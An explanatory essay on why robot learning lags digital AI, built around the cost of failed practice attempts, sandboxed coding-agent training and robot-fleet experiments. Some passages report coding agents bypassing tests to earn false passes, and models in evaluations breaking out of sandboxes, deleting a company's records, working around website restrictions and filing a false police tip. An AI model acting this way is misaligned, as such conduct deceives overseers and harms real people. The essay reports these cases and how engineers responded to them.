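# Why robots learn more slowly than digital AI: the cost of failure in the physical world

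## Where robots stand beside digital AI, and how machines learn by trial and error

Robot learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which machines learn physical skills, such as grasping, pouring or walking, from data and practice. It shares many methods with AI systems that write software, but its results lag well behind. As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with many steps without a person directing each one) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best robots succeed at narrow handling tasks, mostly in settings engineers have arranged for them and with people watching.

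In digital AI, OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November the company's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this length at roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March. By November the newest models had reached about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

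Those test results somewhat overstate the agents' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This error matters a lot for forecasts of automated research, but less for the comparison with robots, which depends mainly on the range of tasks each can do. Anyone can give a chatbot a new kind of desk work, but *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that there is "no robot equivalent to ChatGPT" that the public can try.

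Robots have also had recent successes. In November 2026, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the company had not disclosed the number of trials. Around 5 million industrial robots are at work, but most deployed robots repeat a single job. The more versatile AI robots "remain glitchy", according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The Information's newsletter *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

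The lag is in robots that must learn and adapt. Robots like the 5 million machines have been fast and dependable for decades where an engineer can describe the job mathematically, program each motion and keep the surroundings fixed. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, call this the automatic-control approach and say its weakness is that each new task needs new programming. Expectations for robots that learn are changing quickly. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, who three years ago thought robots would probably not enter daily life in Tan's lifetime and now expects them in five to ten years.

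### Moravec's paradox

This imbalance is older than any of these systems. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers of the time could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but they could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. This is now called Moravec's paradox, the idea that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

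Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and people have practised abstract reasoning for a tiny fraction of that time. We see and move without conscious effort, so we don't notice how much these skills involve. Reasoning feels hard because it is recent and we are not very good at it.

Some parts of this description have held up better than others. Computer vision has improved greatly since 1988, though Newman does not count crowded scenes as solved, and robot hands have improved less. Some kinds of thinking also remain hard for machines. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

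The larger problem is that the evolutionary story explains why people misjudge the difficulty of movement, but not what machines lack. Too little computing power, clumsy hands, a shortage of recorded movements, or practice that is too expensive would each produce Moravec's pattern. The story may still offer a clue, because natural selection is itself a trial-and-error process in which animals died from the errors.

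### Learning to pour a glass of water

A robot arm that has to pour water from a jug into a glass receives a stream of observations from a camera and from sensors in its joints. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns those observations into the robot's next action. For example, given a particular camera image and set of joint angles, the policy might tilt the wrist another half a degree. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and learning means changing those numbers.

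An *attempt* is one try at the task. It starts with a full jug and an empty glass, and it ends when the glass is full, when there is water on the table, or when a time limit of perhaps thirty seconds runs out. (Research papers also use the words "episode" and "rollout".)

The *reward* is a score for how well the attempt went. A simple reward is 1 if the water level ends up between two marks on the glass and 0 otherwise. A finer one also subtracts a little for every gram spilled. Someone or something has to do the scoring, perhaps a person or a scale under the glass. Newsroom America, retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, credits learning from rewards with the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

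*Reinforcement learning* is trial and error guided by that score. After each pour, the training program adjusts the network to make the arm's movements more likely if the attempt scored better than average and less likely if it scored worse. In one of the simplest versions, the adjustment is proportional to R − b, where R is the reward for this attempt and b is the average reward over recent ones. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the arm fills the glass once in ten attempts. Then b is 0.1, so a success counts for +0.9 and a failure for −0.1. If the arm always fails or always succeeds, R equals b and the network doesn't change. For a success rate p, the variance of these scores is p(1 − p), which is largest when the arm succeeds half the time.

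This method needs a mixture of failures and successes, so the common remark that machines learn from failure is imprecise. Early in training, when successes are rare, getting that mixture takes a great many failures.

*Exploration* is trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them, such as tilting the jug faster than before or gripping it lower down. Without exploration, the arm would keep repeating the same pour. Some attempts end badly, and careful engineering cannot prevent all of these failures without also preventing some learning, because an action with a fully predictable result adds no information.

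Each attempt is followed by a *reset*, which restores the scene and the robot to a state from which the task can start again. Here that means emptying the glass, refilling the jug, wiping the table and putting everything back in its starting position. A spill takes longer to reset than a clean pour, and a smashed glass has to be replaced.

The arm can also practise in a *simulator*, a program that computes what the robot's actions would do and what its sensors would report. Spilling water there makes no real mess, and a single command resets the simulation. In RoboCasa Kitchen, for example, a simulated one-armed robot works through 24 kitchen tasks, such as opening drawers and turning faucets, according to GINIGEN-AI's *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*.

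The arm can also learn to pour through *imitation learning*, with far fewer spills. A person steers the arm through the task, say fifty times, while the computer records every observation together with the movement the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy until it makes similar movements from similar observations. This requires no reward and no exploration. But if the arm drifts and tilts the jug slightly too far, the camera may show a view that appears in none of the fifty recordings, because the person never tilted it that far. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next movement is likely to be worse, and the errors can compound until the water misses the glass. Pure copying also gives the arm no way to find a better pour than its teacher's. Reinforcement learning can teach the arm to recover from unfamiliar positions and to improve on the teacher, provided that the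 arm visits those positions and sometimes fails in them. Engineers can combine the two methods, using demonstrations to reach a passable pour and trial and error to improve it.

### Vision-language-action models

A policy that has only poured water into one glass is of little use in a household. The current approach to teaching a robot many tasks is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. With a VLA, the arm's owner could type "fill the blue cup" or "put the jug in the sink", and the same network would handle both. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest robot model as a VLA.

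Psiris and colleagues trace how VLAs developed. Between roughly 2018 and 2021, researchers attached ready-made language and vision models to robots. Those models had learned from web text and pictures, which contain no robot actions, so they could help to recognise the jug or interpret a request, but a separate, hand-engineered controller still moved the robot. According to the survey, policies that turn images and instructions directly into movement arrived in about 2022 and 2023, along with large collections of recorded robot motion. More recent models combine web data with robot experience. Some general-purpose language models can now steer robots too, although they are not VLAs.

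A VLA mainly learns about things from the web, such as what a cup looks like, what "fill" means, and that water goes in at the top. It has to learn how hard to grip a wet handle from recorded movement, which is scarce compared with the web's text, or from practice. A lack of movement data and practice would explain only some of the weaknesses of current policies. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for general-purpose robot policies, reports that existing policies still have limited robustness outside controlled tasks. It lists imprecise positioning and sensitivity to physical variation among the causes, and more practice might well fix both. It also lists poor reasoning over time. In one of its simulated tasks, an object disappears on a conveyor belt, and the robot must remember what it was and later pick out a matching one. A robot could fail this task even with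 perfect motor control and unlimited practice at handling objects.

### How the price of a failure could hold robots back

The thesis to test is that learning requires failures, so what each failure uses up or damages limits how much can be learned. These losses include time, human attention, materials, wear on the machine, damage to equipment and risks to people's safety.

A little arithmetic makes the thesis more exact. Let B be the budget, c the cost of any attempt whatever its result, f the extra cost when it fails, and p the success rate. The budget then buys, on average,

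N = B / (c + (1 − p) f)

attempts. Put in some invented figures for the pouring arm. The working day has eight hours, a pour with its ordinary reset takes one minute, and a spill adds four minutes of mopping. When the arm succeeds nine times in ten it gets through about 340 attempts in the day. When it succeeds once in ten it gets through about 100. The arm practises most slowly just when it most needs practice. The formula also shows that making failures harmless, so that f is zero, would still leave the arm at 480 attempts a day, since c remains.

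N is the number of attempts, and it doesn't measure how much a machine learns from each one. An adult who picks up an unfamiliar jug pours properly on the first or second try. A robot that learned as efficiently would hardly be held back by the consequences of a spill. The thesis would also be wrong if something other than a shortage of attempts limited robots, for instance if the gripper could not feel the jug slipping however long it practised. If the thesis is right, robots should improve faster wherever it becomes easier to make many attempts. If they don't, something else is limiting their progress.

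Failures in the physical world can slow training, testing and deployment, and a remedy for one stage may not help the others. In training, they limit how many attempts the policy can learn from. Imitation learning avoids many of the robot's own failures during training, but it requires people to spend hours giving demonstrations.

Engineers must also run attempts just to measure how often a policy succeeds, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the arm fills the glass in 90 pours out of 100, its true success rate could easily be 85% or 95%, so an engineer who wants to know whether last week's change helped has to run many more. Demonstration videos can't replace these tests because, as Newman warns, a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues write that physical testing is "costly, time-consuming, and difficult to reproduce", and they want every policy tested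 with the same lighting, layout and reset procedure. Their benchmark has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks give quick feedback but miss some of the contact forces, motor errors and sensor noise of the physical world. An earlier benchmark, *RoboChallenge* (2025), ran entirely on real robots and began with 30 tasks around a fixed table and results for five methods.

Once a robot is deployed, its mistakes affect people outside the laboratory. A spill in the laboratory wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but a spill of hot coffee in a care home could scald a resident. Rachman and colleagues give the calculation that worries manufacturers: a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. A policy can therefore be good enough to publish but far too unreliable to sell. This may also slow learning, since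 a robot that never leaves the laboratory never encounters the odd jugs and crowded tables of other people's kitchens.

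## Why failed attempts are cheap in software

When a coding agent breaks a program during training, the training system deletes that copy and opens a fresh one. The files, settings and installed software are data, so a computer can save them before the attempt and restore them afterwards. This makes f, the extra cost of a failure in the formula N = B / (c + (1 − p) f), almost zero.

Engineers call the isolated copy a *sandbox*. The agent can run commands and change files inside it without affecting anything outside. Each sandbox starts from a stored snapshot, called an image. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a paper on training coding agents, describes a collection of more than 25,000 images and a system that can run over 10,000 sandboxes at once, destroying each one after use.

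Restoring a used sandbox exactly is hard. A programmer's usual undo commands restore the project's files, but they can miss newly installed packages or programs still running in the background. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that can compare a used sandbox with a record of its original state and discard it if the two don't match. The service discarded the sandbox after only 8 of 64,199 checks on one set of problems, but after 23.7% of checks on another, where the work often left rebuilt files behind. By default, the service starts a new sandbox each time instead of reusing one.

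An image can also start any number of identical sandboxes, so many attempts can run side by side from the same state. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) found that the number of coding problems its training system processed per second rose almost in proportion to the number of machines.

Software attempts can also be sped up. A computer can often run a game or a simulated robot faster than real time, but better code can't make real water pour faster. The speed of a coding task also depends on the computer, and engineers can improve it. Zhang and colleagues cut the average time for a command from 0.78 to 0.42 seconds by changing how commands reach the sandbox.

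### One training step of a coding agent

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to fix bugs in real software projects. They began with 21,336 problems and kept 7,249. Each problem has a written description of the bug, a snapshot of the project, and tests that a correct fix should pass.

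In each training step, the system picks some problems and makes ten attempts at each, all in sandboxes that start from the same snapshot. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, which provides the exploration. In each attempt, the agent searches the files, edits code, runs commands and reads their output until it submits a repair or runs out of turns. The system then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if the repair passes and 0 if it doesn't, with a deduction for taking too many turns.

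Next, the system compares the ten scores with one another. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, each attempt receives an adjusted score, called its advantage:

A = (R − m) / s

Here R is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of the ten repairs pass and no attempt loses points for length. Then m is 0.2 and s is 0.4, so each success gets +2 and each failure −0.5. As with the pouring arm, training then shifts the model towards the choices that scored above average. Because each attempt is compared with others at the same problem, the agent gets no credit for drawing an easy one. Golubev and colleagues used a variant of this method, which is called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO).

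Before reinforcement learning, the team gave the model a warm-up. They ran it ten times on each selected problem and trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. If the warm-up covered all 7,249 problems, about nine in ten of the roughly 72,000 attempts failed. The team could simply discard those failures. On a standard test of bug fixing, the model's success rate rose from 11% to 20% after the warm-up and to 39% after reinforcement learning.

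A program ran the tests, so no person had to judge any of those attempts. Automatic checking matters as much as the sandbox in keeping the burden of failure low, since a person who spent five minutes on each of 72,000 repairs would need 6,000 hours.

But the checks can be wrong. Some tests produce different results on different runs, so Golubev and colleagues ran them 50 times and removed the problems with inconsistent results. Yan and colleagues found that the results for 15 of 500 supposedly correct repairs changed with the running conditions, such as a blocked network. On two problems, the tests passed even when no change was submitted.

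Agents can also find ways around a test. An earlier Amazon agent used a configuration file to bypass the tests, so the service now leaves such files out of the submitted repair and grades it in a separate sandbox. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, reports shortcuts that exposed grading information. In response, that system hides the project's edit history during each attempt and restricts network access. A false pass does more harm than a failed attempt because training on it makes the wrong behaviour more likely.

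### How many failures it takes to learn something

The pouring arm learned nothing when it always failed or always succeeded. Likewise, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same result, because every advantage is zero.

Suppose a group has G attempts, each with an independent probability p of success. The chance that all succeed is p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixture is therefore

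1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study wasted attempts in *Follow the Mixed Groups*. They point out that an agent searching the web has already made its searches and page visits by the time the group of attempts turns out to be useless.

If an agent solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.99^8, or about 92.3%. The chance that all eight succeed is negligible, so about 7.7% of groups are informative. On average, the system needs about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one informative group, and about 103 of those attempts fail. At five minutes per spill, that many failures would take the water-pouring arm more than a working day.

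The informative group nearly always contains one success and seven failures. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. The other twelve groups have no effect.

The cost varies greatly with the success rate:

| Success rate | Informative groups of eight | Attempts per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
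| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 104 |

Even with larger groups of 16, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 108 attempts per informative group. When success is rare, the number is always close to 1/p, where p is the success rate, because most of the attempts go into finding a single success. A warm-up can therefore quickly save more attempts than it uses. If copying good examples raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, the number of attempts per informative group falls from 104 to 14.

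The last row of the table shows that very easy problems are as wasteful as very hard ones, except that the wasted attempts are successes. In a training run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted uniform groups in 58.77% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. One plausible reason is that the model had begun to solve some problems every time.

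Engineers can reduce the waste by discarding uniform groups and drawing replacements, but this requires more attempts. They can also choose problems of medium difficulty in advance. With groups of eight, at least half the groups are mixed when the success rate is between about 8% and 92%. Duncun and colleagues built a method that estimates each problem's success rate and favours problems in the range where mixed groups have recently appeared. On mathematics problems, it used 29.6% fewer attempts than drawing replacements did, and the trained model was slightly more accurate.

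This kind of selection has a limit, because an agent that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it from its score alone, however many times it tries. It needs an easier version of the task, partial credit or a demonstration. Golubev and colleagues removed problems that their agent had never solved, since these were probably unsolvable.

### What a million attempts cost

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of running an agent's environment: single containers (lightweight sandboxes that share the host computer's operating system), containers under a system that manages many machines, sandboxes rented from a specialist company, and virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer. For a minimal task, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long as the fastest before the agent could run its first command.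 For a realistic task, which included copying a project and running its tests, the gap between those two options shrank to about 1.9 times.

Graviet and colleagues then timed attempts of 150 actions each. The fastest option took 23.4 seconds per attempt and the slowest took 42.5. At those speeds, a million attempts would take between 6,495 and 11,811 worker-hours, where a worker is one running environment. With 10,000 environments running at once, they would take between 39 and 71 minutes. These figures exclude the time needed for the model to choose its actions and for the results to be scored. The researchers work for Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, and the rented sandbox had the fastest start, so their ranking needs some caution. But even the slowest result supports the case that software can run many attempts quickly.

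The Amazon service runs at a similar scale in daily use. Over two weeks in October 2026, it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or more than two sandboxes per second on average. The system normally uses one sandbox for the work and another for grading, so there were probably about half as many attempts as sandboxes. In a later expansion with very small sandboxes, 11,858 were running at the same time.

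Software environments break down too. In one of the service's four groups of training runs, only 69.5% of recorded starts obtained a sandbox, mainly because of faults in the shared system that admits new ones. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on computers at the Chinese company Alibaba and reported in *RollArt* that environment failures affected about one training step in ten. A normal step took 366 seconds on average and a step with such a failure took 513, so the failure added about two and a half minutes but broke nothing.

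The larger expense is the model's own computation. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the specialised chips that run and train the model. In the runs they sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to produce its next action. So the cost of a digital attempt, c in the formula, can be substantial for a large model. But a failure costs roughly as much as a success, apart from any extra turns the agent takes before it gives up.

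### Digital attempts with real effects

Failed attempts in software have few consequences only if they stay inside the sandbox. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets and told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open.

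In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and wrote that it believed none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also faulted the models for tending to disregard evidence that the systems they had reached were real.

The July review found only six such runs among 141,006. But deleting a sandbox could not undo what the models had done outside it. In one incident, a model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted some of its records. Anthropic had to contact the affected organizations and worked with those it could reach to repair the damage.

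In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on during a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

Harm can also come from ordinary tasks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models working around restrictions on real websites and submitting a sensitive form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the form gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal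 evaluations.

All these incidents happened while people were testing or using the models, not training them, but the same problem would arise if an agent trained on live websites. Engineers can often avoid it by copying the part of the world that the agent needs. For example, Duncun and colleagues trained their question-answering agent on a stored copy of Wikipedia, which it could search and read without contacting the real site. They could not have made a similar copy of a police department and its response to a false tip.

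How much damage a failure leaves therefore depends on whether its effects can be reversed, and software doesn't guarantee that. Someone who sends a payment or an email to a stranger, for example, may have no way to take it back. Copying and speed determine how many attempts fit into a day. Digital systems usually offer both, along with reversibility, because engineers can save the state of the agent's surroundings as data, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has no saved state to return to.

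## What each attempt costs a robot

Every attempt takes up a robot's time, wears its joints slightly and may need a person nearby, even when the attempt succeeds and nothing breaks. These demands mostly count toward c in the formula N = B / (c + (1 − p) f), and engineers have fewer ways to reduce c for a robot than for a coding agent.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, split the cost of an attempt into three parts and record all of them:

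cost = (t, d, h)

Here t is the time taken, d is joint travel, and h is the number of human interventions. Joint travel is the total angle through which all the joints turn, in either direction, and it stands in for wear. The robot should then choose what to practise so that the following quantity, added up over all its attempts, is as large as possible:

G − (w₁t + w₂d + w₃h)

G is the competence gained from the attempt. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are how much the owner minds losing a second of robot time, a degree of joint travel or a moment of their own attention. If all three are zero, the robot practises whatever has the highest expected G. According to Telrandhe and Sharma, earlier methods for choosing practice do roughly this, because they treat an 18-second attempt the same as a 48-second one.

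### Two tasks that undo each other

To measure these costs, Telrandhe and Sharma built a small arm from 3D-printed parts and hobby-grade motors. One policy moves a cube from a marked area of the table to a tray, and another moves it back. Each success sets up the next attempt, so a person has to help only when the cube ends up somewhere else. This is a simple form of reset-free learning. The system uses a camera to check the result and stops any attempt after about 48 seconds.

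In a ten-minute pilot, the arm made 11 attempts and succeeded in 6, and a person stepped in once. The five failures took 242 of the 434 seconds (56%) that the policies spent moving the arm, averaging about 48 seconds each, compared with 32 for each success. Near the end, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without gripping it. The scheduling program would have kept retrying forever, because its only rule was to pick whichever task suited the cube's position.

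In October 2026, the researchers compared that rule with one that also asks for help after two failures in a row. The arm ran for 51 minutes in total:

| | Position rule | Help after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 min | 20.1 min |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Share of movement time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
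| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The help rule did worse on every measure, but the experiment was too small to show that the rule caused the difference. If the two rules were equally good, chance would produce a gap in success rates this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The difference in time lost to failures was even less conclusive (p = 0.40). Most of the extra human time went to dealing with cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule. Unnecessary calls for help accounted for only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds.

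A limit on retries helps if failures come in streaks, but there was no sign of that here. After failing to place the cube, the arm succeeded on its next placing attempt 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as its 28 out of 47 overall. Telrandhe and Sharma also replayed the records using a rule that weighs the cost of asking for help against the expected benefit, and found that the arm would never have asked. They have not yet run that rule on the arm, and neither policy was learning during these sessions, so it is still unknown whether weighing the cost of practice attempts makes a robot learn faster.

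The records show that failures took 20% of robot time under the first rule and 26% under the second. Returning the arm to its starting pose and waiting for the camera check of the result together took another 26% under the first rule and 27% under the second. The team had added the return step because the placing policy failed all five times it started from where the previous attempt had ended.

Across both rules, a failed attempt lasted about 32 seconds on average and a successful one about 27. Excluding human help, f was therefore only about 5 seconds, while a full cycle took nearly 40. Many failures were quick because the arm just dropped the cube beside the tray. For this arm and this harmless cube, most of the time went into making the attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

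### Time, wear and people

In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on safer trial and error, a simulated running robot trained for 8 million control steps in about 3.5 hours on four processor cores. A physical robot would need about 111 hours to take the same number of steps.

Robots also lose time between attempts. In *Mulligan* (2026), Ankile, Dong and colleagues timed a session in which a robot made 200 attempts at routing a cable. The session lasted about 5.2 hours, but only 104 minutes of that was recorded motion. Each attempt took about half a minute of movement and another minute of resetting, placing objects and pausing. Human working hours add more delay. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), collecting 200 demonstrations of opening a drawer took about two working days, whereas the simulated part of the training ran unattended for about 11 hours.

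Wear is harder to quantify. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that random exploration on a four-legged robot loosened screws and sometimes ruined motors. The researchers stopped losing motors when they limited the power, but this also limited what the robot could try. Telrandhe and Sharma's measure, joint travel, may miss this damage because a short, violent movement can strain a motor more than a long, gentle one. They have not yet checked the measure against motor current or temperature.

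The objects a robot handles also change with use. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues had a robot hang an oven mitt on a hook about 600 times. The policy stayed the same, but its success rate fell during the day and recovered after the mitt had been left alone for several hours. They suspect that constant handling had gradually bent the mitt out of shape. An engineer who tested one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon could easily blame the second policy for failures caused by the mitt.

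The same robot could usually reset the mitt by itself, but about once in 100 attempts the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, until the team tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back. Mirchandani and colleagues argue that a reset mechanism that fails even 1% of the time requires significant human supervision. Counting interventions can understate that supervision. A person who steps in once an hour may still have to stay for the whole hour, because nobody knows when the next problem will come. Liu (2026) adds in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that tiredness, slow reactions and expense limit how long people can supervise training.

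### From attempts to days

A learner that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 104 attempts to get one informative group of eight. At 48 seconds each, those attempts would take one arm 83 minutes. A million attempts would take about 556 days without pauses or repairs, or more than four and a half years if the arm worked only eight hours a day. In software, 10,000 environments could run the same million attempts in about an hour, not counting the model's computation.

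More robots shorten the wait. Suppose that one attempt in 100 needs a person, as with the oven mitt before the string:

| Robots | Time for a million attempts | Total robot-hours | Interventions | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 556 days | 13,333 | 10,000 | 80 minutes |
| 10 | 56 days | 13,333 | 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 5.6 days | 13,333 | 10,000 | 48 seconds |

The total wear and human work stay the same, but the work comes a hundred times faster. If each problem takes a minute to fix, one person can look after ten of these robots but not a hundred.

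*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a real fleet of 96 two-armed robots that practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. They made 9,834 attempts in 6.9 hours, each typically lasting about three minutes. At that rate, a million attempts would take more than 100 days of that length. On average, only 65 of the robots were attempting the task at any moment. Operators judged each result, reset the scenes and watched for danger, and the whole fleet stopped during their lunch break.

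A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes. Most faults began in computers or networks, and the rest included failures of joints, batteries and sensors. They took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the other robots kept working. Making the robots wait for one another would have lost far more time. The researchers calculated that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts if every update to the policy had required a new attempt from each robot, since one slow reset would have held up all the others.

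Adding robots speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. In *SOP* (2026), a system for improving vision-language-action models (VLAs) through practice, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate at restocking groceries. Two robots took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast as one and used 287 minutes of total robot time instead of 174, so the paper's description of the speedup as approximately linear is generous.

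Extra robots add variety as well as speed. Each has slightly different cameras, joints and surroundings, so a policy trained on many robots is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. After three hours, the four-robot policy in *SOP* succeeded 92.5% of the time and the one-robot policy 80.5%. In the fleet experiment, practice with just eight robots made the policy worse than it was at the start on two of the five tasks. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect a wide enough range of successes to learn from.

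### Google's grasping experiments

In the 2010s, Google tried to overcome the slowness of physical attempts by running several robot arms at once. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, used between 6 and 14 arms to make about 800,000 attempts at picking up household and office objects over two months. The arms began with random movements, which made up about half of all attempts and succeeded between 10% and 30% of the time. A neural network learned to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, and the arms then made the movements it rated most likely to succeed.

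The team had chosen a task in which recovering from a failure took unusually little time and effort. An arm that missed could try again at once, and one that succeeded dropped the object back into the bin. The bins had sloping sides to keep objects from getting wedged in the corners. To check for success, the system measured how far the gripper had closed and compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects now and then. An arm learning to pour has none of these advantages, because the water doesn't go back into the jug after each attempt.

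Levine and colleagues also trained networks on parts of the data to see how much each stage had contributed. The test was to empty a bin of unfamiliar objects, with 120 grasps for each network:

| Share of the attempts used | Failed grasps |
|---|---|
| about 12% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 17.5% |

Going from an eighth of the data to a quarter took about 100,000 attempts and cut the failure rate by 11 percentage points. The last 400,000 attempts cut it by 7.5 points. More practice kept helping, but each improvement took more attempts than the one before. The gripper fingers also wore down by different amounts, so the robots gradually stopped being identical. This made the data more varied, and the system coped by correcting its movements as it went.

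Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reached a 96% success rate on unfamiliar objects with 580,000 attempts, which seven robots made over four months in about 800 robot-hours. If both totals are right, an attempt took about five seconds on average, roughly a tenth of the 48 seconds in the example above. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends.

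Part of the improvement came from wasting fewer attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues started with a simple hand-written policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, then switched to the learned policy once it reached 50%. They also chose a training method that could reuse attempts made by older versions of the policy, since collecting new ones after every update was impractical. Training on this old data alone gave a success rate of 87%. Another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy raised it to 96%, perhaps because the robots could now discover and correct their current mistakes.

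The result was a very good policy, but only for picking things out of a bin. Repeating the effort for folding, pouring and every other household task would have been extremely expensive, and most of those tasks don't reset themselves. Mirchandani and colleagues describe how many researchers turned instead to imitation learning, where people give demonstrations rather than design resets and success checks. After more than 100 hours of unsupervised data collection in their own tests, they found that a robot's own practice improved its policies by around 10%, and that a few more human demonstrations often helped more.

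By 2026, engineers usually combined the two, starting with a VLA or a set of demonstrations and then adding a comparatively small amount of real practice. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots improved one shared VLA to an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. The phone-packing policy from the 96-robot fleet had a success rate of 79.2% after demonstrations and human corrections, and practice raised it to 98.3% without further demonstrations. Its 9,834 attempts were about a sixtieth of the number in *QT-Opt*, though the task was much longer. The robots' own practice therefore looks more useful than it did in 2024, at least with a large fleet and a good starting policy.

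Some training runs on a single robot are shorter still. Ankile and colleagues list recent results ranging from 20 minutes for inserting a circuit board to 31.5 hours and 1,890 attempts for a two-part orange-juicing task. They warn that the times aren't directly comparable, because some include resets and others don't. Many of the fastest methods also kept the starting positions within a few centimetres of each other, so the robot needed fewer attempts partly because it had less to learn.

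### Robots that can survive practice

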